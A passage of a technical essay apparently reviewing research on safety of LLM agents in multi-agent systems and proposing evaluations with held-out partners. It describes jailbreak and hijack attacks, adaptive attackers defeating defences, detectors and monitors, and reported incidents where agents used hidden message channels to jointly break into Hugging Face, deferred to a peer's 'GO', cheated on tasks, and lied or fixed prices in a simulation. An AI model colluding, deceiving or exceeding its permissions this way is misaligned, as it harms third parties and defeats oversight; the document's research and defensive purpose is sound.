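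*NetSafe* placed one dishonest agent in a group of six, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The dishonest agent argued for wrong answers over ten rounds of discussion. The table shows the average accuracy of the other five before and after the discussion.

| Topology | Checking facts | Common-sense questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5% → 84.2% | 64.9% → 65.4% | 86.6% → 83.7% |
| Cycle | 93.9% → 78.2% | 63.9% → 61.4% | 87.1% → 83.9% |
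| Tree | 93.9% → 75.0% | 63.2% → 57.5% | 87.6% → 83.0% |
| Star | 95.0% → 66.8% | 64.1% → 53.5% | 86.7% → 84.8% |
| Complete graph | 94.1% → 80.4% | 63.6% → 58.3% | 87.1% → 85.8% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that more connected systems are more vulnerable to misinformation. But the complete graph, which has the most links, did better than the star and the tree on all three tests.

The attacker's position may explain more. The paper's centrality values for the attacker match a position at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the centre of the star. The attacker was therefore in the least influential place in the chain and the most influential place in the star. The star also had extra links. Its reported efficiency (the average of 1/d over all pairs of agents, where d is the number of steps between them) is 0.833, which fits ten direct links. A plain six-agent star has five direct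 links, and its other ten pairs are two steps apart, so its efficiency is (5 + 10/2)/15, or 0.667.

Other unsafe content hardly spread. When the attacker promoted stereotypes, the other agents still recognized the stereotypes at least 99.6% of the time in every topology. In a complete graph with five attackers writing harmful content, the one normal agent's toxicity score was 0.097, compared with an average of 0.920 for the attackers. Ordinary safety training may already protect a model from openly harmful partners, but a plausible falsehood is harder to recognize.

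*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced one error-prone agent into six existing multi-agent systems and found that chains were the most fragile. Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in systems where all agents exchange messages, and 5.5% in hierarchies. The two studies probably disagree partly because *NetSafe* averages over all the honest agents, while Huang and colleagues score the final output. Most agents in a chain are far from an attacker at its end, but the final output depends on every agent in the chain. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, an agent near the top usually compares several versions of an answer, so it has a better chance of catching a mistake.

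### The same model in different topologies

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a malicious user could get a system of agents to complete harmful tasks. They used 100 browser tasks, 160 coding tasks and 44 desktop tasks, and compared 13 arrangements of roles, topology and memory. They ran all six models on the browser tasks and some of the models on the coding and desktop tasks. The table shows how often GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 completed the harmful task. In the complete graph, which the paper calls a mesh, agents delegate work to one another without a coordinator.

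| Topology | GPT-4o, browser | GPT-4o, coding | GPT-4o, desktop | GPT-5.4, browser | GPT-5.4, coding | GPT-5.4, desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.4% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 11.4% |
| Complete graph | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.8% |

For GPT-4o, the star was the riskiest topology in browser tasks but the safest multi-agent topology in coding tasks. A developer who picks a training topology because it is the riskiest in one setting could therefore be training on one of the safer topologies for another.

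The information available to each agent plausibly explains the differences in refusal rates. In the star topology for browser tasks, a central agent broke the request into single actions, such as clicking or filling in a form, and assigned them to specialist agents without access to the overall goal. This system refused 45% of harmful tasks at the planning stage, compared with 75% for a single agent. In the complete graph, where agents had access to the whole goal, the system refused 78%. In the chain topology for coding tasks, work passed from design to coding, review and testing, and the system refused only 8.1% of harmful tasks at the planning stage. By the time a harmful request reached the later agents, it may have looked like an ordinary specification.

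The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the star had five agents and the other two topologies had four. The division of work also mattered as much as the links between agents. In the browser, a star with one general-purpose executor completed 5% of the harmful tasks, while one with two specialists completed 38%. In a post on LessWrong, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues say they expected the effects to go in the same direction across settings and can't fully explain why they didn't.

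The choice of model mattered at least as much as the topology. GPT-5.4 completed close to 0% of the harmful tasks in the browser and in coding, but 15.9% on the desktop in two of the simpler topologies. Qwen3-VL's rate in the browser rose from 9% when it acted alone to 37% in a star. Llama 70B's rate was highest in a complete graph, at 36%, and almost as high in a star.

Hagag and colleagues also gave every agent access to the full history of actions and reasoning. For GPT-4o, they concluded that sharing more information made one of six combinations of topology and setting consistently safer, made two riskier and had no effect on three. In coding, sharing the full history lowered the complete graph's rate from 20.6% to 15.0% but raised the star's from 17.5% to 23.8%. On the desktop, the complete graph's rate rose from 13.6% to 18.2%, a difference of only two tasks.

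This study varied how models were deployed but did not train them, and the attacker was a user rather than a partner. It therefore shows that an untested topology can be dangerous, but not whether safety training in one topology helps in another.

### Defenders trained in a team

*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained defenders as members of a team. Like Self-RedTeam, it trains attackers and defenders together, but it uses several separate models. The attackers first learn from about 4,000 examples of how to disguise harmful requests. They then keep rewriting their attacks while the defenders try to resist them and solve maths problems.

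A defender's reward depends on both its own response and the team's final output, because otherwise a defender could make a mistake and still earn the full reward if a teammate corrected it. As in Self-RedTeam, the training algorithm compares each reward with an average, but here the average is over the defenders on the same team. If two defenders earn 1.5 and −0.5, the average is 0.5, so the first defender's response becomes more likely and the second's less likely. Safety has twice the weight of task performance in the first half of training and half the weight in the second.

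The team tested the defenders in a chain, a tree and a complete graph, using three types of attack, including UserHijack, in which the attacker changes the user's instructions. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. An agent counts as unsafe if it behaves unsafely at any point.

| Measure | Chain | Tree | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, untrained | 17.68% | 26.26% | 29.29% |
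| Attack success, trained | 4.04% | 5.05% | 11.11% |
| Unsafe agents, untrained | 21.64% | 28.03% | 48.99% |
| Unsafe agents, trained | 3.03% | 7.24% | 28.48% |

Training reduced attack success by 77% in the chain, 81% in the tree and 62% in the complete graph. The share of unsafe agents fell by 86%, 74% and 42%, respectively. Training was much less effective at stopping unsafe behaviour from spreading in the complete graph, where every agent could write to every other.

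The team's final output can hide unsafe behaviour by individual agents. On maths problems with harmful text inserted into the agents' messages, attacks on the complete graph succeeded only 3.33% of the time, but 45.22% of the agents behaved unsafely at some point. Another agent's correction may be enough if the system only writes an answer, but it may come too late if the unsafe agent can transfer money. The paper's text puts the share of unsafe agents below 35% in every setting, but this result and several others contradict it.

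A stronger model can also make the dense topology the safest. GPT-4o-mini received none of this training, yet the same kind of attack succeeded against it 4.55% of the time in the chain and the tree and 0.51% of the time in the complete graph.

These results don't establish transfer to a new topology, because Pan and colleagues don't say which topologies they used in training. The defenders may have trained on all three. Each system also had only three agents, which makes the topologies hard to tell apart. In the tree, two agents exchange messages and a third reads both and writes the answer. Every pair is therefore linked, and the tree differs from the complete graph only in that the third agent doesn't write back.

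*Evo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method from the same group, comes closer to testing transfer. The researchers trained three agents in a chain, with one analysing the problem, one solving it and one checking the answer. The attacks came from a pool that a program kept mutating, recombining and filtering for success. The researchers then tested the agents in the same chain and in a new structure, where a vulnerable agent responds first and three others decide in turn whether to agree with it.

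| Test | Structure | 1.5B model, attack success | 3B model, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | Training chain | 17% → 13% | 43% → 36% |
| JailBreakV | New structure | 22.56% → 17.35% | 51.74% → 46.46% |
| HarmBench | New structure | 69% → 48% | 76% → 68% |

For the smaller model, attack success fell by 24% in the training chain and by 23% and 30% in the new structure. For the larger one, it fell by 16% in the chain and by 10% and 11% in the new structure. Much of the benefit seems to have survived. But the attacks, the number of agents and the kind of task changed along with the structure, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of topology. The paper calls the new structure hierarchical, but its agents still respond one after another, so it resembles the training chain more than a star or a complete graph does.

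### Training on one topology and testing on another

No published study seems to have trained defenders in some topologies and tested them in others while keeping everything else the same. The closest experiment uses a detector that is separate from the agents and monitors them. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents this detector, FGLGuard, a small neural network that reads the agents' messages and the links between them and gives each agent a risk score.

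AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unsafe case a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. Detectors trained on chains, trees or stars had AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.60 on random graphs. A detector trained on random graphs reached 0.70 on random graphs and between 0.80 and 0.85 on the three fixed shapes.

Training thus transferred well from irregular shapes to regular ones, but poorly from a single regular shape to irregular ones. The same might be true of defenders, though the effect could be smaller because a language model gets information about the links only from its prompt and the messages it receives, while FGLGuard takes them as a direct input.

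A detector may also perform poorly on a new system for reasons largely unrelated to topology. The same researchers applied an existing detector, trained on artificial attacks, to recorded agent behaviour, and it scored 0.51. The same design scored 0.70 after they retrained it on recordings from the new setting. *G-Safeguard* (2025), which introduced the detector, reports that it can transfer to larger systems without retraining.

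Developers can also train the connections between agents. In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents communicate through learned links instead of text. Updating only these links, with the agents' weights unchanged, substantially reduced harmful compliance in all three topologies tested. A manufacturer can't use this method if its suppliers' agents send ordinary messages.

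### When nobody takes responsibility

A team can become less safe without any attacker. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. Each team had a star topology, with a manager at the centre and eight coders who couldn't message one another.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both for the test patients, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

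Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. So a model's gap on one task poorly predicted its gap on the other.

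Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves it to someone else to act. A language model read the agents' records and noted whether anyone had tested the finished program on real data, whether anyone had noticed that it was missing sick patients, and whether anyone had tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. The coders had access to the shared files and could run the program, so a lack of information doesn't fully explain this. Many kept to their own assignments, which is sensible for an individual agent but leaves nobody to check the whole program.

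On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on average across the five models. Once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 3.9 points. On the recommender, it shrank only from 12.4 to 10.4. The researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

The researchers then tried to repair the teams. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

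| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One coder becomes safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Manager writes a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and was allowed to change any part of it. Having a lead was very effective on the sepsis task but made no clear difference on the recommender. Combining the lead with the document was the most reliable change. The document didn't make agents test more often, so it probably worked by making their individual decisions more cautious.

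More communication doesn't help much if nobody is responsible for acting on it. The group chat turned the star into a nearly complete graph, but it helped some models more than others. Peer review among agents was also unreliable, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

Another experiment had teams write consulting proposals and compared a flat team of eleven agents with a hierarchy of twelve. With instructions that put business first, Opus 4.7's ethics score on a seven-point scale was 0.81 points lower in the flat team than for a single agent, and 0.95 lower in the hierarchy. Some single-agent results were missing, however, and in the four scenarios with complete data the flat team had the larger drop, 0.68 points against 0.51 for the hierarchy. Both teams scored lower than the single agent in both comparisons, but the experiment doesn't show which structure is safer.

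All the agents in a team were copies of one Claude model, so this is a narrower test than one with unseen partners. But it shows that safety training can fail to carry over when only the agent's place in a system changes. A developer could respond by training a defender both as a safety lead and as an ordinary member, in every position of each topology, though nobody appears to have tried this.

### A test with new shapes and sizes

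A developer could train a defender in chains, stars and random graphs, and hold out trees and complete graphs for testing. The systems should have at least four agents, because a star of three agents has the same links as a two-way chain. *AgentSafe* (2025) tested a different kind of defence in systems of four to ten agents, and a similar range would work here.

| | 4 or 6 agents, as in training | 10 agents |
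|---|---|---|
| Chain, star or random graph | Familiar shape and size | Only the size is new |
| Tree or complete graph | Only the shape is new | Both are new |

The partners, tasks, roles and message format should be the same in all four conditions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, lists eight system features that can affect safety and recommends that researchers state which of them vary. Message format needs particular care because a new topology often comes with a new scaffold that wraps messages differently. A second training run should swap the topologies, training on trees and complete graphs and testing on chains and stars. Otherwise, the result might only show that complete graphs are harder.

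Evaluators should run the same tests on the untrained model, because a difference between topologies may have existed before training. In *AdvEvo-MARL*, attacks on the trained defenders succeeded more often in the complete graph than in the chain, by 7 percentage points, but the gap was already 12 points for the untrained model.

The attacker should appear in every position equally often, so that a central attacker in one topology isn't compared with a peripheral one in another. One attacker makes up a quarter of a four-agent system but a tenth of a ten-agent one, so the developer should run the larger systems both with a single attacker and with the same proportion of attackers as in the smaller systems.

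Two further variations would help explain a failure. The first is whether every agent sees the user's original request or only the first or central agent does. If the defender fails only when it can't see the request, it probably needs more context rather than more training partners. The second is whether the prompt tells agents who can see whose messages. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), which studied coordination games with dishonest players, included this information in some trials and applied the same limits without mentioning them in others. A defender that is safe only when its prompt describes the topology may have learned to rely on the description.

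The developer should record the attack success rate of the whole system, the share of unsafe agents, over-refusal, and how often a single unsafe message makes the defender unsafe. Suppose this single-message rate is 10% in five-agent chains. By the earlier calculation, about 3% of the other agents will become unsafe in a chain and 13% in a complete graph. If the measured share in the complete graph is close to 13%, the defender handles each message as well as before, and removing links may help more than retraining. If the share is 30%, the defender probably handles messages worse in the new topology, perhaps because several partners repeat the same unsafe claim, and it needs practice with that.

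## Testing the finished model with held-out partners

When training ends, the developer knows how the defender does with its training partners and perhaps with a few validation partners. The final test uses the partners that the developer has kept aside, and it has four steps:

1. Freeze the defender, so that nothing about it changes during the test.
2. Run fixed attacks that models from held-out families wrote in advance.
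3. Let a new attacker train against the frozen defender, then measure its success in scenarios it hasn't practised.
4. Pair the defender with honest partners, and measure over-refusal and how often it finishes the job.

The developer has to freeze the defender's system prompt, scaffold, stored memories and any filters as well as its weights, because all of these can affect its behaviour. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on a safety system that learns from experience. The system puts a guard and a set of safety rules around a DeepSeek model and revises the rules after every task. The researchers stopped the revisions after 512 tasks, used 200 other tasks to choose a version of the guard, and then tested the frozen system on 300 more, 200 of which came from four scenarios it had never encountered.

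If the developer changes the defender after seeing the results, the partners in that test become validation partners, and the next final test needs new ones.

### Why fixed attacks overstate robustness

Fixed attacks take few resources to run, and testers can use exactly the same ones on the original model and the trained defender. A high success rate clearly shows a problem with the defender, but a low one is much weaker evidence of robustness, because a fixed set measures the average attack while a determined attacker looks for the best one.

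Suppose 2% of the attacks a model might write would succeed against the defender. A fixed sample of 100 attacks would show a success rate of about 2%. But an attacker that can try 100 independent attacks and see the results has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one that works, which it can then reuse.

Fixed attacks also become outdated. They were usually written for earlier models, as were the competition attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted, and the defender may have trained on similar ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

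### Training a new attacker against the frozen defender

The new attacker should come from a held-out family, because an attacker that starts as a copy of the defender's base model would mostly test the defender against a new training run rather than an unfamiliar model family. The developer should also train a second attacker from the held-out family against the original model, with the same amount of compute, to check that such an attacker can succeed at all.

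The developer needs three separate groups of scenarios, one to train the attacker, one to choose its best version, and one to measure the success rate for the report. If the groups overlapped, the attacker could score well by memorizing what works in particular scenarios, or the developer could pick a version that got lucky.

Attack success depends on how long the attacker trains, so the developer should measure it at several points during that training. If the success rate is still rising when the compute runs out, the last measurement probably underestimates what a longer attack could achieve. Further training of the attacker also made the ring attack work again on KataGo after the program had learned to resist it. A developer could set the attacker's compute budget as a share of the compute used to train the defender, though a very small share was enough to beat KataGo.

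### What a zero means

*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an arena in which any attacker can face any defence. Each defence is a filter around a chatbot, not a model with its own safety training. The filter can block or rewrite incoming messages and edit the chatbot's replies. The chatbot holds invented secrets, such as account numbers, so a judge can check whether a leak is real.

The researchers paired four defences with four chatbot models. The defences were two designs, each run on a large and a small Mistral model. The stronger design looks for suspicious patterns in each message, asks a language model to rate the message's harmful intent, and searches the reply for confidential data. The minimal design asks a language model one yes-or-no question. The table shows how often a single attacker succeeded in runs of 30 rounds. The GPT-4o column averages three runs, and a dash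 marks a pair that the researchers didn't test.

| Defence | Defence's model | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 3 27B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage | Large | 0% | 3.3% | – | 0% |
| Three-stage | Small | 0% | 0% | – | 0% |
| Minimal | Large | 4.4% | 0% | – | 63.3% |
| Minimal | Small | 13.3% | 0% | 3.3% | 70.0% |

With the defence in the last row, attacks succeeded 0% of the time when it protected Gemini and 70% when it protected Ministral. A developer who tested it only with Gemini would have thought it perfect. In one 30-round run, a minimal defence blocked nothing, but the chatbot refused every attack by itself. The usual measure therefore gave the defence a success rate of 100%, but the rate was 0% when Shen and colleagues counted only the attacks the defence had stopped.

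They conclude that the chatbot model matters more than the defence. The table doesn't really support this ranking, because replacing the small minimal filter with the three-stage one also changed the result by 70 points when the chatbot was Ministral. Either a cautious chatbot or a good filter was enough to stop this attacker, which succeeded often only when both were weak. The size of the defence's model made little difference. With Ministral and the minimal filter, it changed the outcome of two rounds in 30.

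The same ambiguity affects tests of a trained defender. If few attacks succeed, the reason could be the new training, the original model's caution, or a filter in the scaffold. The developer should therefore run the attacks on the original model too, and record which component stopped each attack.

The zeros are also weak evidence about other attackers. Even if the rounds were independent, no successes in 30 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 9.5%. The rounds probably weren't independent, because the attacker received hints based on earlier ones. Three runs of the weakest defence with GPT-4o had success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. If every round had an independent 13.3% chance of success, a run with no successes would happen only 1.4% of the time. Whole runs seem to go well or badly, so 30 rounds with one attacker provide much less information than 30 unrelated attacks.

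Shen and colleagues hadn't recorded which model ran each chatbot and had to work it out from request logs, which left two of the four identifications less certain. A developer should record the exact version of the defender, partner, judge and scaffold in every test.

### Safe and useful at the same time

Honest partners should come from the same held-out families as the attackers. If the defender refuses a Gemma attacker, the developer can check whether it also refuses honest Gemma agents. The developer should also test the model from before safety training on the same tasks, because some failures may have nothing to do with that training.

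The developer should measure safety and task success in the same encounters. If the defender finishes 60% of its jobs and 30% of all jobs have an unsafe outcome, the share it finishes safely could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on how many of the unsafe jobs it finished.

Cheng and colleagues measured this share directly. The table shows some of their results for 1,024 tasks with the DeepSeek model. SafeHarness is an existing set of safety rules and controls.

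| Protection | Unsafe outcome | Task completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 22.7% | 19.2% |
| Guard | 28.1% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| SafeHarness | 40.4% | 43.7% | 30.8% |
| SafeCoEvo | 14.0% | 76.1% | 70.0% |

The guard prevented most unsafe outcomes but raised the share of tasks completed safely by only about five percentage points. SafeHarness allowed more unsafe outcomes than the guard but also completed more tasks safely. A developer who looked only at unsafe outcomes would have missed this. The experiment tested protections around a model rather than the model's behaviour with new partners, but the same metrics would work for a defender.

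### Testing cooperation with strangers

An honest supplier still wants a higher price than the manufacturer does. Researchers call such situations mixed-motive because the partners share some interests but have others that conflict. So a defender could refuse very few offers, finish every order and still negotiate poorly.

Melting Pot is the best-known test of this kind for game-playing agents. Leibo and colleagues created about 85 scenarios that call for skills such as building trust, returning favours and coping with deception. The agents already know the environment, so only the other players are new to them. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) calls these players the background population.

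The Concordia contest applied this idea to language-model agents. Smith and colleagues had the agents haggle, organize strikes, choose a pub with friends, negotiate an alliance between villages and compete in a reality show. Contestants wrote only the scaffold, so the agents differed in their instructions, memory and planning but not in their weights.

Each agent was tested in two modes. In resident mode, copies of the agent made up most of the group and a few unfamiliar agents joined them, which showed whether cooperation would survive selfish newcomers. In visitor mode, the agent joined a group of unfamiliar agents and had to work out their conventions. The best agents then played one another in the last round, a form of cross-play between teams.

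The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents were clearly better than a simple baseline that tried to act rationally. Scores were 10 to 20 points lower, out of 100, in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Some failures occurred because the underlying model occasionally produced irrelevant text.

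These scores measure cooperation, so a high score doesn't necessarily indicate safety. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline, and manipulative agents need it too. Sellers who agree to keep prices high are also cooperating, at their customers' expense. But the two modes would be useful for testing a defender. The manufacturer could place one supplier's agent among several copies of its buying agent, then place a single buying agent among a group of suppliers' agents.

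### When agents follow their peers

Recent incidents suggest what else to include in these tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It intended each agent to work alone, but the agents found a way to leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. Together they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack.

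Agents recognized that the attack was outside their tasks. According to METR, they joined because they expected the results to be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused before running unauthorized code. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission. Other agents refused to take part.

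More than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in the attack. An ordinary agent would probably follow its peers less often. Most agents found the board while looking for ways to cheat on impossible tasks, so they already had a reason to welcome the suggestions they found there.

OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through a collaboration tool. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that some agents communicated through improvised channels during training, even when this tool was switched off. OpenAI found in the agents' records that serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common over one training run. It believes that the habit began as a generalization from training with the tool. Testing this interpretation would require a similar model trained without the tool.

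Anderson goes further and writes that OpenAI believes training agents to work as subagents played an important role in making them defer to one another. But OpenAI's explanation of the training's effects is about unauthorized collaboration. It discusses deference as a related problem and says its agents were not discerning enough about whom they worked with. The deference is well documented, but there is little evidence about its cause, and METR didn't investigate how training produced it.

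A test for the manufacturer's buying agent should therefore include a partner that claims to approve a payment without the authority to do so. In some scenarios, the partner could set a deadline or say that other agents have already agreed. The test should also include orders that no agent could complete. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 22% of tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

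The developer should run these tests both in the scaffold that customers will use and in a more basic one. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production scaffold and system prompt could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure. Testing only in that scaffold could miss tendencies that would appear in internal use.

### Side effects of training against hostile agents

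OpenAI is building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorized instructions. Such training needs careful testing, because Anthropic said that training against adversarial agents was part of the reason Claude lied and formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena.

Anderson writes that this behaviour disappeared with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without that component. Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, gives a slightly different account. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and did neither of the other two.

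Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 has substantially lower rates of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, than Opus 4.7. This fits Anthropic's explanation, but the company also dropped some business-specific training, and new model versions usually differ in other ways too. To isolate the effect, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with hostile partners and one without, and put both in the same market.

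Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes four experiments that could be part of such a test. The four sources in the first experiment followed a script, and the other three experiments used only Claude agents, so the results don't measure transfer to new model families. The last column gives possible ways for a developer to adapt each situation for the buying agent and held-out partners.

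| Situation | Result with Claude agents | Version for the buying agent |
|---|---|---|
| One of four sources sometimes lies | With frequent lies, decisions were about 85% accurate for Mythos 5 and 62% for the Sonnet models | One supplier misreports its stock |
| A group has to recognize the importance of facts that only single members know | Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, other models 17% to 36% | One honest supplier correctly contradicts the others |
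| Three to eight sellers set prices | With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by round three, and they matched prices even without one | A rival buyer proposes a joint limit on offers |
| Three agents have incompatible instructions | All models sabotaged their peers, but 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce | Another department's agent keeps reversing an order |

In the first two situations, a defender that trusts nobody will do well with the liar and badly with the honest supplier who disagrees with everyone else. Anthropic warns that making agents more or less sceptical overall would improve one result and worsen the other. Mythos 5 did best in both, however, so a model can get better at judging when to trust a partner. A developer should report the two results separately, because an average could hide the fact that a defender has only become more suspicious.

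### How to read the results

The table below is a template for reporting the final test, filled with invented results. Each family supplies a set of fixed attacks, an attacker that trains against the frozen defender, and an honest partner. Each percentage for a single family comes from 400 independent scenarios. The interval covers the trained attacker's success rate against the defender.

| Partner's family | Fixed attacks | Trained attacker, original model | Trained attacker, defender | 95% interval | Over-refusal | Honest jobs completed |
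|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (training) | 3% | 60% | 6% | 4% to 8% | 4% | 91% |
| Llama (held out) | 4% | 55% | 12% | 9% to 15% | 6% | 88% |
| Gemma (held out) | 3% | 48% | 9% | 6% to 12% | 22% | 69% |
| Mistral (held out) | 5% | 50% | 33% | 28% to 38% | 5% | 89% |
| Held-out mean | 4% | 51% | 18% | 0% to 50% | 11% | 82% |
| Worst held-out result | 5% | 55% | 33% | 28% to 38% | 22% | 69% |

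With fixed attacks, the defender looks almost as safe with new model families as with Qwen, but with trained attackers there is a transfer gap of 12 points. Most of the gap comes from Mistral, whose attacker still succeeds a third of the time.

For a single family with success rate p and n independent scenarios, the interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 √[p(1 − p)/n].

This reflects only chance variation in which scenarios came up. Another Mistral attacker might find a better or worse strategy, just as repeated runs in *ACEA* varied between 0% and 20%. The developer should train several attackers from each family and report the range of results.

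The interval for the mean is so wide because it is based on only three families, treated as a sample of those the defender might meet. If the developer pooled all 1,200 scenarios and ignored the families, the interval would be 16% to 20%, but it would apply only to these three attackers, and the manufacturer also wants to know about others. Even the wide interval is only a rough guide, since developers don't choose families at random.

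The worst result can look worse than it is because of chance. If three attackers all had a true success rate of 10% and the developer tested each on only 50 scenarios, the highest measured rate would be nearly 14% on average. The worst partner is therefore worth retesting on new scenarios. In this table, the difference between Mistral and the others is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of scenarios.

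Gemma has the lowest attack success rate of the held-out families, but the defender also refuses 22% of Gemma's honest requests. Some of the apparent safety may come from the defender refusing more of Gemma's messages in general, whether or not they are attacks. If the manufacturer looked only at the 11% average, it would underestimate how many legitimate requests it would lose from suppliers that use Gemma.

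The manufacturer should also combine the families' results differently for hostile and honest partners. Attackers can choose whichever model works best, so the 33% is the most relevant figure for security even if none of the manufacturer's suppliers uses Mistral. Honest suppliers don't choose their models to cause trouble, so the manufacturer can average the over-refusal rates, weighted by how many suppliers use each family. If 80% use Llama, 10% use Gemma and 10% use Mistral, and all send the same number of requests, the expected over-refusal rate is 0.8 × 6% + 0.1 × 22% + 0.1 × 5%, or 7.5%.
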